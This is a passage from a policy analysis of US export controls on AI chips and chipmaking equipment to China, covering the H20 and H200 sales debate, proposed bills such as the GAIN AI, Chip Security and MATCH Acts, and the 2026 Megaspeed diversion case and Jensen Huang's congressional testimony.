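The administration's main argument for selling was that Chinese developers would come to rely on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted them to "get addicted to the American technology stack". ITIF explained how this might work. Nvidia's chips run CUDA, its own software platform, which the most popular AI programming tools support. Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN. Switching takes time and money, so developers who start on Nvidia's chips tend to stay. Each sale also takes revenue from Huawei and helps pay for Nvidia's research.

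Nvidia made a similar argument about the H20, in more commercial terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* reports that Nvidia shared an article by Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host, and added that the controls had "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership". In April 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, was still calling the loss of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

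Beijing's refusals support the premise of this argument but undermine the policy. Chinese officials discourage purchases because they, too, think that buying American chips would hold back Chinese ones, but Chinese companies won't become dependent on chips they don't buy. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had already objected that the H20 decision clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Four days after Trump's H200 announcement, Sacks said "they're rejecting our chips" and signaled that he wasn't sure the strategy would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

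ITIF, by contrast, thought Beijing's September ban showed that American controls had given China exactly what it wanted, a home market without foreign competition. But Beijing closed the market itself once Washington reopened it, so Huawei would probably have had much of that protection even without the American controls.

ITIF also warned against comparing single chips, because Huawei competes by linking large numbers of them. Its planned Atlas 950 system joins 8,192 chips and has 6.7 times the processing power of an Nvidia system with 144 processors. It uses 57 times as many processors, so each one has about an eighth of the processing power of one of Nvidia's. The design may well suit customers, but it needs more chips than Huawei can make. McGuire concluded in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could not catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

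ITIF and Hammond agreed that China has plentiful electricity but drew opposite conclusions from it. ITIF thought electricity was the real bottleneck for AI, and that China had spare computing capacity and didn't need the H200 to compete. Hammond thought chips were the one thing China lacked. His reasoning is stronger, because a country with spare electricity and too few good chips has the most to gain from buying chips. ITIF itself reported "strong demand" for the H200 among Chinese companies, which is hard to explain if they already had enough computing capacity.

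The opponents of sales have not been proved right either. Hammond expected tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to flow into China, but recorded H200 sales come to roughly $3 billion. He correctly judged Chinese companies' demand, as their orders show, but misjudged their government's response. Ginn saw the tension between Beijing and private firms as an opportunity and argued that sales could widen it, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Nvidia H20 export debate* (2025).

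Both that hope and the small scale of the sales depend on decisions in Beijing. By the Institute for Progress's ratio, releasing the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would give China about 2.4 times its own yearly output of AI computing power, so China's restraint so far is a poor reason to think the American policy is safe.

In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published a letter in which its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed a rolling threshold as a compromise. The chips American companies sold to China could be only slightly better than those China makes, and China's total AI computing power would be capped. These limits would reduce the military risk but make the offer less attractive to a government that was already turning down better chips.

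### What the sales cost American buyers

The July letter also argued that every chip for China uses scarce parts that could have gone into chips for Americans. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress examined this claim for the H200 and found that it depended on when Nvidia made the chip. It found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would deprive anyone of chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

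Newly made chips were different, because they compete with better ones for the same high-bandwidth memory. An H200 needs six stacks of it, while a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs eight stacks of the same type:

100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks

600,000 stacks ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Making 100,000 H200s for China could therefore delay about 75,000 B200s. The institute calculated that the United States would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained, because the B200 is much faster.

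The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output, so the institute presented its figures as maximums. If memory makers could replace half of the 600,000 stacks, only 37,500 B200s would be delayed, and the American loss would fall to about 0.85 times China's gain. The calculation also assumes that all the delayed chips would have gone to American customers. If only 75 percent had been bound for them, roughly the American share of the world's AI computing power, the original ratio of American loss to Chinese gain would fall from 1.7 to about 1.3.

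Still, the assumption of fixed supply was roughly correct in early 2026. All three major memory makers had sold out their production for the year. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March to wait for Beijing's approval, it reportedly moved the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. By then it had made about 250,000 new H200s for China, which by the institute's method could have delayed up to 187,500 B200s. While Beijing kept such chips out, any delays fell on American customers, and the United States gained no influence over Chinese developers in return.

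Congress had considered a law against this, the GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks. It would have made chip sellers fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argued for it in a September letter to the Senate. Nvidia denied there was a shortage, but Huang had just told investors that "everything's sold out". The group argued that if Nvidia was right and chips were plentiful, the bill would not stop it from selling to China. That is mostly true, but Nvidia would still have to prove that no American buyer was waiting, and in a long shortage the bill could amount to a ban.

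Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure from the NDAA. Congress left it out of the final bill, and BIS then put a similar condition in its January rule.

Hammond's opposition to H20 sales does not show that he or FAI supported the bill. Only Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Oren Cass of American Compass signed the September letter. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* names six signatories of a later letter, none from FAI.

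### Ball on chipmaking equipment

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at FAI who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was more concerned about chipmaking equipment. In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on November 20, Ball (2025) said the United States had failed to deny China this equipment, which he called "perhaps even more important" than advanced chips. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for FAI.

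The most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019. ASML's previous generation of machines, called immersion machines, uses deep ultraviolet light. These machines can make ordinary chips for cars and appliances at what the industry calls 28 nanometers. They can also make 7-nanometer chips, which are good enough for AI, if manufacturers expose a layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

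Dutch rules let certain Chinese firms buy some of these older machines, such as the NXT:1980i, to make ordinary chips. Ball said the buyers then stockpile them or move them to advanced production lines. China relies on the older machines because it can't buy better ones. He said every Huawei chip and all of China's high-bandwidth memory are made with ASML's immersion machines.

This kind of diversion is hard to police, since a company can move a machine between production lines without exporting or selling it. The 2022 chip controls reflected a distrust of civilian buyers' promises, which would also favor banning the older machines outright. But Ball didn't estimate how many machines Chinese firms had diverted, so his testimony doesn't show how much AI chip production a stricter rule could have prevented.

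He described two further gaps. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research can't sell many of their tools to China, while Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell tools that do the same job. Tokyo Electron's sales to China have risen as a result, so American firms lose revenue and China still gets the equipment. Chinese companies can also buy specialized components, including some for extreme ultraviolet machines, and use them to build their own equipment.

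Ball wanted Washington to persuade its allies to match its controls and, if that failed in the near term, to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods that contain American technology or are made directly with it. The rule could be effective where foreign toolmakers depend on American parts, but it could also anger the allies whose cooperation he wanted and give their companies a reason to replace those parts. Neither approach would remove the machines already in China.

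Ball set aside the debate over chip sales as "not my focus today", but he did say that chip controls threaten to deny Nvidia and AMD the worldwide base of software and developers that supports their lead. ITIF and the administration had used much the same argument to justify sales, though Ball didn't recommend any.

His emphasis therefore differs from Hammond's, but their positions are compatible. If a chip ban sends customers to Huawei, equipment controls limit how many of them Huawei can supply. Even Ginn, who wants Nvidia to sell to China, thinks restricting lithography machines is reasonable, according to TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn* (2025).

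## China's AI strategy, chip diversion and the bills in Congress, 2026

In 2026 Hammond turned to what China does with the computing power it has, which chip controls can't settle. In May he and Farrell Gregory published an essay on the subject, *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in American Affairs. They argued that Americans measure the AI race by benchmark scores, the size of data centers and progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would outperform human experts at almost everything. China's government puts more weight on using AI across its economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70 percent "deep integration" of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and never mentions the United States.

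Gregory and Hammond did not claim that China has given up on AGI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, say they are pursuing it through ever larger language models, and other Chinese researchers expect it to come from robots that learn in the physical world. But perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that most of the benefit goes to the people who find uses for it.

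### Central targets and local money

According to the essay, Beijing sets the direction and local governments compete to follow it. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) requires provinces to contribute their own money. Local officials win promotion by showing results in the sectors Beijing favors, so they copy each other's successful policies and try to outbid each other for companies.

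Local governments offer compute vouchers, for example, which typically cover 30 to 60 percent of a company's bill for renting data center time to train a model. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek, has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing's city government repays 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent of the cost of foreign compute, so the Chinese option can be priced about 17 percent higher before the subsidy and cost the customer the same after it. The voucher therefore helps Chinese chipmakers as well as AI companies.

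Guizhou, a poor and mountainous southwestern province, has cheap hydroelectric power, a mild climate, and more than fifty data centers that run computing work for the coastal cities. It has no leading AI company. Gregory and Hammond put its expected 2026 capacity at 190 exaFLOPS (190 quintillion operations per second). They equated this to about 47,000 H100s, or a quarter of the compute at one Memphis site owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

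That conversion uses about 4,000 trillion operations per second for each H100, roughly the speed Nvidia advertises for sparse 8-bit calculations. At the chip's ordinary 8-bit speed, about half that, Guizhou's total would equal some 96,000 H100s, or half the Memphis site. If the province counted 16-bit operations, its total would about match the whole site. The argument would still hold, because one American company would have about as much AI compute at one site as a whole province that specializes in data centers.

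The essay is less clear about who gave Guizhou this role. It says a 2022 national plan, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", forced western provinces to specialize, but later says the successful provinces found their roles without instructions from Beijing. Most other provinces crowded into the same industries, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

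### Does compute still come first?

Gregory and Hammond blamed China's shortage of compute partly on American export controls, as FAI had predicted in January 2025. But they wrote that the shortage had also helped steer Chinese companies toward practical uses of AI. They thought China's strength in those uses and in physical production generally "could very well offset" America's lead in the most advanced models. If they are right, the controls have helped push China toward the part of the AI competition it is more likely to win.

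But widespread use also requires compute, because every factory or office that uses a model needs chips to run it. This is why FAI wanted to control the H20. Chinese cities would probably not spend so much on vouchers if compute were cheap and plentiful. The essay is therefore compatible with FAI's earlier work, though it predicts less benefit from a lead in chips. It also calls for America to train more technical talent and build faster. Guizhou's largest data-center zone got 130 dedicated transmission lines, while an American project can wait up to ten years for permits and a grid connection.

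The essay's evidence is mostly targets, budgets and buildings. It does not show that Chinese companies benefit more from AI than American ones do, and Xi's complaint suggests that some of the money is wasted.

### AI as a national security matter

FAI uses "national security" to cover several dangers, including military and economic ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter Hammond signed in August 2026, called advanced compute critical to intelligence, cyberwarfare and weapons. The cyber danger had become concrete by December, when the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organizations to replace their encryption because of advances in AI (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). The August letter also described compute as a source of "enormous economic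 advantages", and Hammond had defended federal science funding to a House committee on similar grounds in February 2025.

The most far-reaching concern is that China might reach AGI first. A system that does AI research as well as the best humans could speed up work on its successor, so a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive economic and military advantage. Gregory and Hammond called this common American view "not so much wrong as incomplete", because even a superintelligent system adds little to prosperity until people use it.

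These dangers call for different policies. If a few months' lead in AGI would be decisive, even a short delay to China's laboratories could justify expensive controls. Economic power depends more on the total compute a country can use over many years, and China may eventually make enough chips of its own. Chip controls are least effective against military uses that need only one good model, since a small number of diverted chips could be enough to run it.

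Critics of the race story say companies tell it to serve their own interests. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies warned Washington against restricting open-weight models, calling them a foundation for American leadership, Fortune (2026) reported. In December, Jensen Huang made a similar case for selling chips abroad. He told Congress that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, according to Alois (2026) in *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today*. Anthropic had used the same rivalry with China to argue for stricter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Companies draw opposite conclusions from the race, each suited to their own business, so "we must beat China" is a poor guide to policy without further evidence.

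The objection is weaker against FAI's position on chips. FAI has opposed Nvidia over sales to China and cloud companies over rented compute, and Hammond backs location checks that chipmakers dislike. David Cowan, an FAI fellow, called Nvidia "a national security risk", according to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Foundation for American Innovation*. Hammond does agree with the industry on faster permits for data centers. But his willingness to oppose the richest company in the field makes a commercial motive less likely, though it doesn't show that he has judged the danger correctly.

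### The August letter

Hammond signed the letter of August 27 with Chris Griswold of American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, the campaigning arm of the Heritage Foundation. They asked the two top Republicans in the House to include three bills in the final NDAA for 2027. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved all three:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act (42 votes to 2, in January) would write the ban on selling China the most advanced chips into law. Sales of lesser chips could go ahead only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply.
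- The Chip Security Act (42 to 0, in March) would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are.
- The MATCH Act (36 to 8, in April) would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment.

The signatories' most striking evidence was "recent reporting" that they said indicated Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. They did not identify the reports, so this remains an allegation. If true, it supports the Chip Security Act much more than the AI OVERWATCH Act, because selling Blackwell chips to China was already illegal and a second ban would not have stopped smugglers. The words "at least partly" leave open that Moonshot also used chips in other countries. Rented chips were still largely outside the controls in August, and none of the three bills is mainly about them.

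The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrain the president more than it would restrain smugglers. According to McGuire, it would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months, so the administration could not approve them as it had approved the H200. It would also give Congress advance notice of certain sales and a chance to block them by joint resolution. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (ITIF, 2026), Castro objected that this would create political uncertainty even for sales that meet every existing rule. Congress would rarely block a sale that the president wanted, because he can veto a joint resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. The delay and publicity might still discourage buyers.

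### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act leaves some choice of method. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, software that authenticates a chip and regular check-ins with a server. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, favored measuring delays, which engineers have demonstrated on H100s. A server sends the chip a message and times its reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 45 milliseconds to answer over fiber.

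A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, unless someone has copied the secret key it uses to identify itself. A slow or missing reply is much weaker evidence of diversion, because the chip could be in China, switched off or on a poor connection, and someone has to inspect it to find out. The bill would therefore give BIS better leads, but BIS would still need the inspectors Hammond requested in 2024. Chipmakers would also have to report signs of diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

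The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that location checks would create new weaknesses that attackers could exploit, both in America and in allied countries that use the chips. Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replied that the bill "explicitly forbids" all three. That overstates the passage it quotes, which says only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and does not ban them.

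The security objection is also easy to overstate, because a chip that only answers a timed message gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that an outsider can turn off. Lost sales may be the more practical risk. Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20, and a legal duty to report a chip's location would give other governments reason to do the same.

### The MATCH Act and the allies

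The MATCH Act follows the course Dean Ball recommended to Congress in November 2025. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American controls. After that, Washington would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to apply American controls to their companies. According to McGuire, the act would ban exports of all of ASML's immersion machines to China.

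The bill would also stop foreign companies from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories. American toolmakers already can't do this work, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Export bans don't affect the machines China has already stockpiled, but a servicing ban would, because the machines need constant maintenance and new parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without servicing, they might all stop working within a year.

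ChinaTalk doubted that the factories would halt so quickly. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Chinese suppliers might replace some parts, perhaps including the lasers that light the lithography machines. China's own etching and deposition tools are close to good enough, but its lithography machines are not, so a failure of ASML's machines could set China's advanced chipmaking back by years.

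CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives the critics' case. ASML earned 27 percent of its 2025 revenue in China. The Dutch and Japanese governments would face a foreign deadline to change their own laws, and China could retaliate against them. After the Dutch government took control of the chip company Nexperia in 2025, China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut plants in Mexico. CSIS also doubted that BIS could manage the negotiations, because many of its experienced staff had left and it had cut back contact with foreign governments. Without skilled negotiators, 150 days of diplomacy could achieve little before the threat takes effect.

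ChinaTalk answered that Washington had negotiated with both countries for years without closing the servicing gap, and that both had tolerated worse, including threats to annex Greenland. But it noted that European governments defied American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and President Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

CSIS also warns that the act could worsen a memory chip shortage that had already raised prices by about 90 percent in early 2026, because China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, depend on ASML's machines. This effect is hard to avoid, because the same machines make both ordinary memory and the high-bandwidth memory for China's AI chips.

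CSIS also expected further restrictions to speed up China's efforts to make its own tools, and argued that America gains more leverage by keeping China dependent on foreign ones, though that leverage is worth little if America never uses it. In December 2025, four months before Congress took up the MATCH Act, China had already told its factories to buy half their equipment at home. By CSIS's figures, Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs. China is pursuing self-reliance anyway and is furthest from it in lithography, so controls on those machines are likely to delay it the most.

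### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

In November 2026 a possible case of large-scale diversion brought the bills new attention. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, and American officials suspected it of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. The title of Castro's article refers to separate suspicions that a former Megaspeed executive had worked for Chinese intelligence. The article describes a 2024 inspection in Malaysia, where Commerce Department officials reportedly found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes, raising concern that it was on its way to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it is cooperating with inspections and has hired an American law firm to review its inventory. Singapore is also investigating.

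McGuire, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, listed several warning signs about Megaspeed. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company and three weeks after BIS barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. It had no customers or data-center experience and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean.

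In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire thought one of them might have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Suppliers can sell to Aivres without a license because the controls do not cover Chinese companies inside the United States.

None of this establishes how many chips reached China, if any did. At the $23,500 per H100 that Anthropic used, $4.8 billion would buy about 204,000 H100s if none of it went to other equipment. Even if Megaspeed had bought only H100s and diverted every one, they would make up less than a third of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in the middle estimate of smuggling through 2025. Alibaba's commitment also raises the possibility that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them. A location check would not detect this,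 because the chips would be where their owner said they were.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified twice in the first week of December, in a closed House session and then before the Senate Banking Committee. Some articles from mid-November call him the former chief because he stepped down on November 12, but the board reinstated him on November 23, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* that he denied Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Yet he told the senators he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips there. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes him as saying on an earlier trip to Taiwan, "There's no evidence of any AI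 chip diversion."

Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang said he could not answer for companies that bought chips from his customers. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. If Nvidia can't trace its chips beyond the first buyer, there is a strong case for an independent way to trace them. The episode also bears out Hammond's warning in 2024 that BIS lacked the means to follow a growing trade, since two years after the inspection in Malaysia the public still had neither proof that chips were missing nor a count of them.

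Neither FAI nor Hammond appears to have commented publicly on Megaspeed or Huang's testimony.

### The November rule and the defense bill

On November 16, before Huang testified, the administration announced the rule on remote access and Southeast Asia, which limits the large-scale rental that Hammond had wanted controlled since 2024. The rule's new license requirements cover Singapore, so a company like Megaspeed could no longer avoid review because of its address alone. They also cover Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where Gregory and Hammond had said Chinese cloud companies make up for their shortage of compute at home.

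McGuire welcomed the rule but thought Washington needed to do more against smuggling. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is only a regulation, which a later administration could repeal or stop enforcing. The Remote Access Security Act would give the limits on rental a firmer basis in law, though Castro feared that a broad version would burden legitimate cloud services abroad. He preferred targeted enforcement to any of the new bills. The Megaspeed case counts against that view, because enforcers had apparently seen warning signs in 2024 and the company kept receiving chips.

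As of December 5, the three bills in the August letter had not become law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The August letter cited reports that a package of amendments to the Senate version included all three bills, with a stronger MATCH Act than the House committee had approved. McGuire expected Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year, including the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts.

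The White House could still obstruct the bills. CSIS judged in the spring that such bills conflicted with the administration's policy of exporting American AI technology and easing tensions with Beijing. The GAIN AI Act was dropped from the previous NDAA after the White House opposed it. Trump, who must sign or veto the new NDAA, had personally intervened to get Huang reinstated, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations*.
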